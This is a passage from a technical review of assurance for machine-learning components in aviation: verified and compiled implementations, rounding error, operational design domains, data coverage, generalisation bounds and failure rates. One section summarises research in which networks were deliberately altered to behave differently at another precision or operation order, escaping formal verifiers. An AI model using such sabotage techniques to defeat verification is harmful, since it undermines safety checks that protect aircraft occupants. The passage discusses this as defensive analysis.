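Developers can use the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. This would help because a disagreement between two ordinary implementations does not show which one is wrong. However, the proofs do not rule out errors introduced by the C compiler, and they do not help with a network that uses any operation outside the verified subset.

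*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends another exchange format, NNEF, so that engineers can record how they divide the work among parallel units and trace each part back to the trained model. The researchers treat semantics preservation as the main aim of the draft industry standard for implementation. They demonstrated the method on an NVIDIA Xavier, an embedded computer with a GPU.

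This deals with a decision that a purely mathematical description leaves to the compiler. However, the team wrote the program in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system. Engineers can therefore trace the model to the source code, but they can't trace it from there to the hardware because NVIDIA's software is proprietary.

### Testing, generating code and qualifying tools

The most direct way to compare two models is to run them on the same inputs. This works on any chip, including one whose design is secret, but a small sample proves little. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a compiled model makes a different decision on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs will reveal no difference about 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent inputs with no disagreements.

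Li and colleagues built a test that keeps drawing inputs until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit. It corrects for checking the results repeatedly, which would otherwise raise the chance of a model passing by luck. They ran it 840 times on models from two widely used compilers. In each run, they made small random changes to one input and tested whether the decision differed in more than 0.1% of cases. The test accepted the compiled model in 817 runs, rejected it in four and reached no conclusion in 19.

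These results suggest that ordinary compilation seldom changes decisions, but each applies only to small variations of a single input. For a runway detector, the team would do better to draw images from across the ODD, which the method allows if the draws are independent.

Generating C source code from the MLMD makes an implementation easier to review, because engineers can apply DO-178C much as they would to handwritten code. Valot and colleagues did this for both helicopter networks and compiled the code without optimisation. They still had to adjust the exported ONNX files manually because the code generators did not support some operations. None of the generators could handle the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the team rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. Each of these changes needs its own review. Unoptimised C may also be too slow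 for a large vision network.

A team that does not want to check a tool's output each time can qualify the tool instead. The effort this takes depends on the harm the tool could do. Cima and colleagues explain that DO-178C separates tools that could insert an error into the airborne software from tools that could only fail to detect one. A code generator is in the first group, and a program that compares test outputs is in the second.

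Qualification also does not resolve ambiguity in the description. A qualified converter that follows the older padding rule would consistently produce the wrong output. When the vendor releases a new version, the team has to assess the tool again.

### Formal equivalence and error analysis

A formal equivalence check covers all inputs at once. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a tool that puts the graphs of two implementations into one structure and applies proven rewriting rules. For example, if one graph calculates 2(*x* + *y*) and the other 2*x* + 2*y*, a rule shows that they are equal. In tests on two software libraries for language models, the tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems.

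The tool missed three known bugs, so a clean result is not conclusive. It also ignores rounding, because it checks whether two implementations represent the same mathematical function. In exact arithmetic, a graph and its reordered version are the same function.

Other checks work on the exact bits of a circuit. *EquivFusion* (2026) compares a PyTorch specification with the logic gates of a chip. In one 32-bit example, it found the two were not equivalent because the hardware treated some intermediate values as signed numbers. The 8-bit pattern 11111101 means 253 as an unsigned number but −3 as a signed one, and widening it to 32 bits gives a different pattern in each case. Bit-level checks are valuable for an FPGA, where the developer can inspect the logic, but they are harder to apply to a whole network with millions of weights.

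A quantised model and its 32-bit original compute different functions, so they cannot pass an equivalence check. Engineers can instead try to prove a limit on how much the two differ. *SimCert* (2026) describes how to do this by analysing both networks together, layer by layer.

An example with a single weight shows why analysing the two models together gives a tighter bound on their difference. Suppose the original model calculates 0.5*x*, the 8-bit version calculates 0.50196*x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1. If engineers analyse the models separately, they learn only that one output lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the other between −0.50196 and 0.50196. Those ranges allow a difference of just over 1. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.00196*x*, so the difference is never more than 0.00196.

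Rounding errors can be analyzed similarly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, derives a limit on how far they can move a network's output from its value in exact arithmetic. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives and add more. If every layer can double the incoming error and add one millionth, the limit is 1 millionth after the first layer, 3 millionths after the second and 7 millionths after the third. Two computers that each stay within 7 millionths of the exact result differ by at most 14 millionths.

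This gives a tolerance that holds for every input in a region, which test runs alone cannot provide. The tolerance also holds for any order of additions in an ordinary sum of products. But the worst-case error compounds from layer to layer and can be far larger than the real error. In 16-bit floating point, Murray's limits became too large to be useful.

*TAO* (2025) describes a compromise in which each operation has its own tolerance, based on both theoretical rounding limits and percentiles of measured errors. When two results disagree, the procedure traces the disagreement to a single operation. Tolerances based on measurements are tighter than worst-case limits, but they are not proven bounds.

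### When a proof describes an idealised network

Some developers want to prove properties of a network, for instance that small changes to an image never alter its classification. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, usually assume exact real-number arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so the proof may not apply to it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can make a proof false in practice. For several implementations of the same image classifiers, they found pairs of similar images that the running network labelled differently, even though a verifier had guaranteed they would get the same label. Rounding errors differed between implementations, so they searched for failures in each one separately.

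In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extended the objection to verifiers that allow for rounding in their own calculations but still aim to describe the exact network. Szász and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee correct conclusions about the deployed network, particularly if the order of operations can vary. They also altered networks so that they behaved differently at another precision or in another order of operations. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. None of the verifiers they tried detected every alteration.

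It is less clear how much this matters for an ordinary network. Murray looked for failures of exact-arithmetic proofs in three normally trained classifiers and found them only when the proof covered image changes of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none at the sizes researchers normally study, between 0.141 and 0.3. The search could have missed some, but for most images the margin was much larger than the possible rounding error.

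Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million. One network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. An exact-arithmetic verifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search disproved the guarantee for 24 of them.

The two kinds of altered network need different defences. Running the test set on the flight computer would immediately expose a network whose accuracy falls to 0.11% there, but not Murray's, which still performs well on the test set. A developer that trains its own model has little reason to expect sabotage, but one that buys a trained model should not assume that the model's rounding errors are small.

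One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. In exact arithmetic, the verifier multiplies the size of the allowed image change by a limit on how fast the winning class can lose its lead. If the lead is 1.0, the rate limit is 3 and the change is at most 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.9, so at least 0.1 remains. Murray's method also subtracts the limits on rounding error for the original image and for the changed one. The proof holds if those two limits add up to less than 0.1.

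Murray tested the method on networks for images and tabular data. It took milliseconds per input and rejected every guarantee that the searches had disproved. On all but one of the original models, it rejected few valid guarantees. For the remaining model, extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the valid guarantees it had rejected. A computer checked the mathematical theory, but not the program that applies it. The theory covers networks of fully connected layers with simple activation functions, so it would need extending for a typical runway detector, which uses convolutions.

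Developers can also restrict the arithmetic on the flight computer. Szász and colleagues accept that a proof can hold for a deployed network if the order of operations, precision and rounding are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. Another advantage of an FPGA is that the developer can control all three. If a GPU may change the order of operations from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order.

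The generated C code already specifies the order of operations, but verifying it directly is not yet practical for large networks. When *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested existing program verifiers on neural networks written in C, the verifiers left most cases unsolved and got some wrong.

Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another solution, because integer arithmetic avoids floating-point rounding. The proof then has to use the quantised weights and the chip's exact rules for overflow and scaling.

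## Describing the operating conditions and collecting data that cover them

Even a bit-exact copy of a trained model can perform badly in conditions missing from its training and test data. To guard against this, a team describes the operating conditions in writing before collecting data.

### The system's domain and the constituent's domain

EASA asks for this description at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and is part of the concept of operations, a document that describes who will use the system, for what purpose and within what limits. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the ML constituent. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the system level, so a self-driving car's ODD corresponds to an aircraft system's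 OD.

Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. The OD describes the flight, but the network works on sensor data, so parameters and ranges can change between the two:

- A range can shrink. Suppose operators want to use a landing system in visibility down to 3 kilometres, but the runway detector is reliable only above 5. The ODD then starts at 5 kilometres, and the system needs another source of guidance between 3 and 5.
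- A range can grow, though EASA treats this as exceptional. If the aircraft banks by up to 30 degrees on approach, the team might train the detector up to 35, because models often perform worst at the edge of their training data.
- New parameters can appear, such as image brightness, contrast or the blur from a vibrating camera.
- The range of one parameter can depend on another. On a 3-degree approach, an aircraft is about 260 metres up at 5 kilometres from the runway and 26 metres up at 500 metres. Separate ranges of 20 to 300 metres for height and 500 to 5,000 metres for distance would also admit an aircraft 300 metres up at a distance of 500 metres, which would have to descend at 31 degrees.

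### An ODD for a collision-avoidance network

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through these steps for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system. Its two neural-network components are VCAS, which advises the pilot on climbing or descending, and HCAS, which advises on turning. The networks compress large lookup tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers.

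The OD table has 37 entries. Both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet at up to 600 knots, climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and broadcast their positions by radio. The table excludes adverse weather. The researchers used it to derive a separate ODD for each component, with 16 entries for VCAS and 18 for HCAS.

The ODD omits some parameters, such as latitude and longitude, that don't affect whether a pilot should climb. It also replaces the altitudes of the two aircraft with the difference between them, which is the only altitude information VCAS needs. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at 5,000 feet per minute, the gap closes at 10,000 feet per minute. VCAS has a time horizon of 60 seconds, so the ODD covers differences from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The HCAS table's horizontal limit of 122,000 feet is consistent with the same reasoning, since two aircraft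 approaching head-on at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles, or about 121,500 feet, in a minute.

These ranges then determine what data developers need to collect. For VCAS, they need enough samples across the full range of altitude differences. For HCAS, they need encounters with hard turns as well as straight flight paths, or the network may fail when an aircraft manoeuvres sharply.

Both ODD tables also have a column that gives each parameter's distribution, or how often each value occurs. Werner and colleagues filled it in for only seven parameters in each table, all of them constants. They left the rest until after data collection because those distributions depend on the data. But a distribution copied from a data set will always match it, even if the encounters in it are odd. To check the data against this column, a team would need to take the distributions from an independent source,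 such as radar records of real traffic.

The ODDs unrealistically set two of the constants, the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error, to zero, so read strictly they exclude every real flight. A pilot who takes five seconds to start a climb of 2,000 feet per minute is about 170 feet lower than one who reacts instantly.

The table format also cannot express ranges that depend on each other, such as height and distance on approach, or conditions that change over time, because it lists each range separately. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a formal modelling language might help.

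### From parameters to data requirements

Under DA-04, the applicant sets quality requirements for the data on each ODD parameter. These cover accuracy, resolution, labels, protection against corruption, traceability to the source, and whether the data will still apply when the component is in use. EASA expects that the requirements could be stricter at higher assurance levels.

A requirement may need different values in different parts of the ODD. Suppose a runway is 34 pixels wide in an image from 5 kilometres away and 340 pixels wide from 500 metres. If the system estimates distance from the runway's width, a label that is two pixels too wide makes the runway seem about 280 metres too close at 5 kilometres, but only 3 metres too close at 500 metres. A team might therefore require more precise labels for distant runways.

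The data management objectives, DM-01 to DM-08, cover the steps from these requirements to finished data sets. In slides for the close of a research project, EASA (2024) describes DM-08 as a step to confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Finds sources and collects data that match the ODD | Chooses airports, seasons and times of day |
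| DM-02 | Checks the labels against the requirements | Has a second person label a sample again |
| DM-03 | Defines the preparation steps | Lists every crop and colour correction |
| DM-04 | Defines and documents the cleaning | Decides what to do with overexposed images |
| DM-05 | Documents how data become input features | Usually nothing, because the network learns its own features |
| DM-06 | Divides the data into three sets | Keeps all images from one approach in the same set |
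| DM-07 | Verifies the data throughout | Counts the images for each condition |
| DM-08 | Confirms that the ODD and data sets were appropriate | Reopens the ODD if tests reveal a missing condition |

Data cleaning needs care because it can remove difficult cases. EASA lets the applicant keep, cap or remove outliers, depending on their effect on data quality. An image with the sun in the lens is an outlier in brightness, but it may be well within the ODD. If the team deletes all such images, the detector will perform better in the test than in service.

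Filling gaps in data can also do harm. EASA mentions replacing a missing value with the average for the data set. Suppose a radar track shows an aircraft at 3,000 feet, then a gap, then 2,800 feet. If the average altitude in the data set is 20,000 feet, the repaired track contains a jump of about 17,000 feet that no aircraft could fly. Interpolating between the neighbouring points would give 2,900 feet.

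The newer drafts keep the same approach. EASA told Halldale that, under NPA 2025-07, organisations will have to define an operational domain for each AI system and ensure that all three data sets accurately represent the conditions of use. The draft also covers traceability, independence, labelling and bias. All four have counterparts in Issue 2, so most of a data plan that follows Issue 2 should remain useful.

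*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 03 extends the checks for completeness and representativeness to training scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from a fixed set of labelled examples. The essay also reports that EASA calls the OD and ODD a "proxy" for traceability, because engineers can at least check that an output occurred within the declared conditions.

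### Complete data and representative data

A data set is complete if it includes every kind of condition in the operational design domain. It is representative if the conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. EASA also expects representative data to be independent samples, which consecutive video frames are not.

The following invented example shows a runway detector and two test sets, each of which has one property and lacks the other:

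| Condition | Share of approaches | Runways missed | Images in set A | Images in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 80% | 1% | 250 | 41 |
| Dry, dusk | 10% | 4% | 250 | 5 |
| Rain, daylight | 8% | 3% | 250 | 4 |
| Rain, dusk | 2% | 20% | 250 | 0 |

Set A is complete but not representative. The detector misses about 7% of the runways in it, but only 1.84% in service. Set B has nearly the right proportions but is incomplete. If it had enough images of the three conditions it includes, the team would measure an error rate of about 1.5%, which is close to the true 1.84%. However, they would learn nothing about rain at dusk, when the detector misses one runway in five. Gaps like this are common in small samples. A random sample of 50 approaches has a 36% chance of including no rain at dusk.

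Set A is easier to repair. If the team knows how common each condition is, it can weight the results accordingly: 0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.84%. This works only if the 250 images of each condition are typical of that condition. No weighting can repair set B, because it contains no images of rain at dusk. Representativeness still matters for a generalisation bound, which relies on the assumption that development and in-service data come from the same distribution.

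For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. But testing one parameter at a time can be misleading because it doesn't check combinations. In the example, 10% of approaches take place in rain and 12% at dusk. A data set with 78% dry daylight, 12% dry dusk and 10% rainy daylight passes both tests because it has the right shares of rain and dusk, but it contains no approaches in rain at dusk.

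Images also vary in ways that no short list of parameters can describe, such as the background around a runway. EASA mentions principal component analysis as one method for checking this variation. It reduces each image to two or three numbers, which the team can plot. EASA expects the points of a complete data set to fill the plot evenly, and treats gaps and clusters as possible problems. But a gap may correspond to a combination of conditions that never occurs, and a representative data set will form clusters around common conditions. The team therefore needs to know whether it is checking completeness or representativeness before it interprets the plot. EASA also wants the team to set requirements for its method in advance, so that it doesn't keep whichever test gives a good result.

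### Covering every pair of parameters

The most direct way to check completeness is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the data in each combination of ranges. With ten parameters of five ranges each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Even a million images would leave at least 89% of the combinations empty.

Pair coverage, which the applicant must confirm under IMP-12, is far easier to achieve. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, for a total of 45 × 25 = 1,125. Each image covers 45 of these combinations, so the team needs at least 25 images, and in practice perhaps a few dozen.

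If a detector fails whenever a wet runway coincides with a low sun, a test set with full pair coverage will expose the fault. It can still miss other kinds of failure:

- Three conditions may have to occur together. Ten parameters form 120 groups of three with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 in total. Fifty images can cover at most 50 × 120 = 6,000 of these, or 40%.
- The failure may be intermittent. If the detector misses 20% of wet runways in a low sun, a single image of that pair will reveal nothing four times out of five. The team needs 14 independent images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.
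- The failure may affect only part of a range. If the lowest range for the sun's height runs from 0 to 10 degrees, an image at 8 degrees covers it but will not reveal glare that occurs only between 2 and 3.
- The failure may develop over time, for instance if the camera needs two seconds to adjust after the aircraft leaves a cloud. Separate images do not show this.
- The cause may be a condition that is not in the ODD at all.

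Some pairs cannot occur, such as falling snow and an air temperature of 30 °C, and the team has to justify leaving them out. Pair coverage also does not account for how common each condition is, so it provides no evidence that the data are representative.

A sensible compromise is to test the most important parameters more thoroughly. If the safety assessment identifies four of the ten as critical, they have only 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Thirty images for each come to 18,750, which many projects can manage.

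### What the MLEAP project found

Counting combinations works only when a team can assign each image to a range. EASA commissioned a project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to investigate more general methods, among other topics. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024, with €1.475 million from the EU. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, describe three aviation use cases:

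| Use case | Conditions the data had to cover | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | Noise, accents, speech rates and names of checkpoints | 10% word error rate |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | Indoor and outdoor images, with acceptable light and blur | 95% accuracy |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | The full ranges of the lookup tables, divided among 45 models | Behaviour similar to the reference system |

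The speech data show how a large collection can still be incomplete. The system had to handle French and Chinese accents. The slides from EASA list four collections from outside Airbus, totaling about 34 hours, with Czech, Slovak, German, French, Australian and American accents. Chinese accents are listed only for Airbus's own 150 hours. A team without those recordings could have collected ten times as much speech from the outside sources and still had no Chinese accents.

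Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references on how to assess them. They tried the most promising methods on small public data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the use cases. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images but did not help with speech, which the team had converted into lists of numbers called embeddings.

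No method could isolate even a few of the factors, mainly because none was designed to. A poor result may therefore show that a data set has a defect, but not whether the defect is a missing condition, a wrong proportion or something else. Belkacem and colleagues conclude that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. EASA drew on the project's interim findings in Issue 2, where it also expects a case-by-case assessment with several methods, so an applicant can't just compare a completeness score with a pass mark.

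The project recommends that the team use the ODD to specify the data it needs before collection, then use the model's errors after training to find out what is missing. For instance, if a damage detector repeatedly overlooks dents near rivets, the team can collect more photographs of rivets even if no statistical test showed a gap.

### Simulated and synthetic data

Some missing data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, such as images from an approach at the limit of what the aircraft can do. EASA allows teams to fill gaps by altering existing images or by adding synthetic data from models and virtual sensors. For the test set, it prefers real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

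EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing calculation, and allows their test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The PYCASX networks are similar because they imitate lookup tables. Each table entry is the correct answer by definition, so comparing a network's output with the table directly measures how well the network imitates it. This comparison does not test whether the table gives good advice in real traffic.

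Altered images have to remain plausible. Rotating an image by 10 degrees reasonably imitates the view from a banked aircraft, but flipping it left to right reverses the number painted on the runway, which never happens in service. Altered copies also add less evidence than new images, because ten rotations of one photograph still show the same runway in the same weather.

A team can examine the fidelity of synthetic images by comparing them with real ones. EASA describes a "discriminator", a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the expected distribution. It should give suitable data a high probability and unsuitable data a low one, and the team can check this without labelling any images. When applied to rendered images, the discriminator might react to a harmless difference, such as file compression, or miss a small one that causes the runway detector to make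 errors.

It is more informative to compare how the detector behaves. The team records the aircraft's position during real approaches, renders the same views in the simulator, and runs the detector on both versions. Here are invented results for 500 pairs of images:

| | Found in rendered image | Missed in rendered image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real image | 455 | 5 |
| Missed in real image | 30 | 10 |

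The detector misses 15 runways in the rendered images (3%) and 40 in the real ones (8%), so simulation understates the miss rate by 5 percentage points. The 30 runways that it missed only in the real images are the best ones to examine for the cause. The renderer might have left out tyre marks, for example, or drawn the runway edges too sharply.

The team can make this comparison only where it has real images, but synthetic data are most useful where it has none. A simulator that performs well on clear days may still render fog badly. The team can collect a few real images in fog to check the simulator, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the detector gives the same result for the real and synthetic versions of 20 foggy approaches, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

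### Conditions that nobody listed

Like a simulator, an ODD covers only what its creators thought to include. The collision-avoidance work suggests that this is a real problem. The MLEAP team's ODD for ACAS Xu has six parameters, while the equivalent table for HCAS has 18. Werner and colleagues criticise the shorter list for omitting how fast an aircraft can turn and for not specifying the type of aircraft, which means helicopters could end up in the data.

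The longer list is broader in only some respects. Seven of its 12 additional parameters are constants. The MLEAP version covers distances up to 185,318 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second (about 711 knots), while the HCAS limits are 122,000 feet and 600 knots. Two expert teams thus chose different parameters and ranges for a function that engineers have studied for years. An image-based runway detector involves many more conditions.

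One answer is to search for conditions more systematically. Werner and colleagues divide the surroundings into layers, diagram the objects and their properties, and consult standards and existing data sets. They also recommend tracing the signal from the object to the sensor to find anything that might interfere with it. For PYCASX, the diagram added one parameter, the pilot's reaction time, and an existing data set for VCAS added none. These results do not show how many conditions are still missing. The method also assumes that anything not on the list has no effect. Werner and colleagues say developers must validate this assumption, but a team can only test the effect of a condition that someone has identified.

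Data from real operations offer a better defence, because randomly chosen flights include conditions that nobody listed. If an unlisted condition affects one approach in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 approaches has an 86% chance of including it. For a condition that affects one approach in 100,000, the chance falls to 2%. The team still has to notice the condition in the data, so the MLEAP advice to study the model's errors is valuable. If several missed runways have construction work beside them, the team can add construction work to the ODD and collect more examples.

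Monitoring in service may catch some of the remaining cases. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts in Proposed Issue 03 that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the function. If flights lasted two hours and an unlisted condition on one approach in 100,000 always led to a catastrophe, there would be one catastrophe per 200,000 flight hours, a rate 5,000 times the limit for a large airliner.

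## What test results can prove about performance in service

A test set that represents the ODD is still a sample, and a second sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. In Issue 2, EASA addresses this uncertainty in two objectives. The applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds" while preparing for training (LM-04) and checks them against the test set after training (LM-14).

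### What the two objectives ask for

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on the development data and its expected error in operation. Under a generalisation bound, this gap is smaller than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and many teams each trained a model on a freshly drawn data set, at most 5% of the models would have a gap of 2 percentage points or more, but no team could tell whether its own model was one of them.

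The bound then becomes a margin in the safety assessment. If the assessment allows an error rate of 5% and the bound is 2 percentage points, the model may make errors on at most 3% of the development data. If the model can't meet that limit, EASA suggests constraining the training to get a tighter bound, or changing the system's architecture.

As an example of LM-14, suppose a runway detector misses 1% of the runways in its training set. The team has proposed a bound of 2 points, so it expects a true miss rate below 3%. Missing 40 of 2,000 test images (2%) is consistent with that, while missing 90 (4.5%) contradicts it. A pass means little unless the bound is small, because a team that predicted a gap below 55 points would pass with almost any model.

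### One fixed model and independent samples

The simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a single model that the team fixed before it looked at the test data:

P(|*R* − *M*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Here *R* is the model's true average error in the test conditions, *M* is its measured error, *n* is the number of independent test samples and ε is the margin. The error on each sample must lie between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the model misses the runway and 0 if it finds it.

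Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of samples the team needs:

*n* = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

To know an error rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the team needs ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445 samples. Halving the margin to 0.005 quadruples the number to about 73,778. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so the required sample size is the same for a deep network as for a small one.

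With 2,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3 points, so the true error could be as high as 5% when the measured error is 2%. The margin is this wide because the inequality has to hold for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. If each result is either an error or not, the team can instead use exact binomial limits, which are about 1.4% and 2.7% for 40 misses in 2,000 images.

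The required sample size also depends on the model being fixed. If the team tries fifty versions on the same data and keeps the best, it has to divide δ by 50 to cover all of them, which raises the requirement for a margin of 0.01 from 18,445 samples to about 38,005.

### Bounds that account for training

Training chooses from far more than fifty versions. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the same calculation would require about 111 billion samples. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to measure how much freedom training had to choose among those settings.

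One measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A straight line can separate three suitably placed points into any two groups, but it cannot do this for any four points, so its VC dimension is 3. EASA gives this bound for a model family of VC dimension *d* and *n* training samples:

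gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ))/*n*]

The bound holds for every model in the family at once, so the team may choose its model after seeing the data. With ten million samples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3 percentage points for a family with a VC dimension of 1,000. For a dimension of one million, it is about 55 points, which is useless for a safety argument. Reducing that bound to 1 point would take about 124 billion samples.

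PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") measure how far training moved the model. Before seeing the training data, the team chooses a probability distribution over possible networks. After training, it chooses a second distribution, usually concentrated around the trained weights. The bound depends on the divergence *K* between the two. In a common version, the average gap is at most

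√[(*K* + ln(2√*n*/δ))/(2*n*)]

With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 50 gives a bound of about 2.4 points, and a divergence of 5,000 gives about 22 points. A large network can have a large divergence because each of its many weights can contribute to it. The bound also describes the average over networks drawn at random from the second distribution, but an aircraft carries one frozen network, so extending the guarantee to that network requires a further argument.

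*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) stresses the need for an accurate complexity term because increasing the sample size yields diminishing returns. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the training set is unreasonably large. Until tighter bounds are available, it lets applicants use bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity, but these require a large test set in addition to the training data.

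### Aviation's failure rates

Safety assessments use much smaller numbers than 0.01. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, uses the conventional limit of one in 100,000 per flight hour for hardware failures with major consequences. EASA's initial exclusion of items at levels A and B also leaves major as the most severe class permitted.

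Hoeffding's inequality would require about 18 billion samples for a margin of one in 100,000. A test without failures needs far fewer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

| Target failure rate per trial | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
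|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

If each trial is a flight hour, 300,000 trials would take one aircraft 34 years of continuous flight. The last row, for catastrophic failures on a large airliner, calls for more trials than any test programme could run.

Real-world test sets can be far too small to prove that a system meets its required failure rate, as with the vision-based landing system that Durand and colleagues describe. Its runway detector must fail on no more than one approach in 10,000, and showing this would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The real-world test set has 3,488 images from nine flights. If each flight contained one approach and the detector succeeded on all nine, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%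 per approach.

Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate in a simulator. Their algorithm chooses informative combinations of distance and glide slope angle, runs the detector on them, and fits a simpler model that predicts where in the ODD the detector fails. They then weight the predicted failures by how often each combination should occur. In an example that they deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, the estimate was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. They suggest improving the detector or restricting its use, such as to the last two nautical miles.

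This takes far fewer tests than random sampling, but the result depends on the simulator and on the simpler model's predictions between the tested points. In the example, each test point is a single position on the approach, while the requirement is for a complete approach. Converting a result for single positions into one for a complete approach requires knowing how failures at neighbouring positions are related.

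### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

An hourly failure rate depends on how often the model has to perform its task, as in the obstacle detector example from Delseny and colleagues. It also depends on how the rest of the system handles a wrong output.

Dalla Corte gives conversion formulas for three kinds of failure. Suppose a detector processes six images a second, or 21,600 an hour, and misses the runway in 1% of them, independently each time:

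| What makes the system fail | Chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| One miss | Almost 100% |
| At least three misses in six successive images | At most 42% |
| Six misses in a row | About 1 in 50 million |

Dalla Corte's own formula gives a probability of about 1 in 280 million for six misses in a row. It divides the hour into 3,600 separate seconds, but a run of misses can start partway through one second and end in the next, so failure is about six times more likely than the formula suggests.

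A tracker follows the runway from one image to the next and can bridge a short gap, so the last row is closest to how a landing system might work. However, successive images are not independent. In the extreme case, a detector that misses 1% of images misses every image on 1% of approaches and none on the others, which leaves the tracker with nothing to follow on one approach in 100. Dalla Corte lists correlation over time as a source of uncertainty that developers must analyse, and leaves the hourly formulas out of the main safety process because they rely on strong assumptions such as independence.

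Correlated errors also reduce the evidence in a test set. If each flight supplies *m* images and the errors on any two images from the same flight have a correlation of *r*, then *n* images provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The nine test flights of Durand and colleagues supplied an average of 388 images each. With a correlation of only 0.1, their 3,488 images would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the Hoeffding margin would grow from 2.3 points to roughly 14. A team should therefore report the number of separate approaches as well as the number of images.

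System architecture can make up for a weak detector. Durand and colleagues add a health monitor that checks for implausible runway shapes and sudden jumps in position, and the wider system compares the result with satellite navigation and radio landing aids. If the detector gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of these errors, the combination fails on one approach in 100,000.

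Proving that the monitor catches 99% of the detector's wrong positions is difficult, because it has to catch about 300 of them without missing any. If wrong positions occur on one approach in 1,000, the team needs about 300,000 approaches to collect that many, which is as many as it would need to test the detector and monitor together. Testing them separately saves work only if the team can produce the detector's failures with less effort, for instance in a simulator, and can show that these failures are no easier to catch than real ones.

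Running several models side by side raises a similar problem. If three models each fail independently on 1% of inputs, at least two will fail on the same input about 0.03% of the time. But models trained on the same images may share weaknesses, and Dalla Corte warns that such estimates may be optimistic for highly correlated models.

### When service data differ from test data

These calculations apply to service only if test data and service data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of situation is as likely in service as in testing. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the sampling term of the error identity, not the domain term.

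The total variation distance, *D*, measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of situations. For an error that is either 0 or 1, the situations in which the model fails form one such set. Its probability is *R*(*f*, *T*) in the test conditions and *R*(*f*, *S*) in service, so the two error rates can differ by at most *D*:

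|*R*(*f*, *S*) − *R*(*f*, *T*)| ≤ *D*

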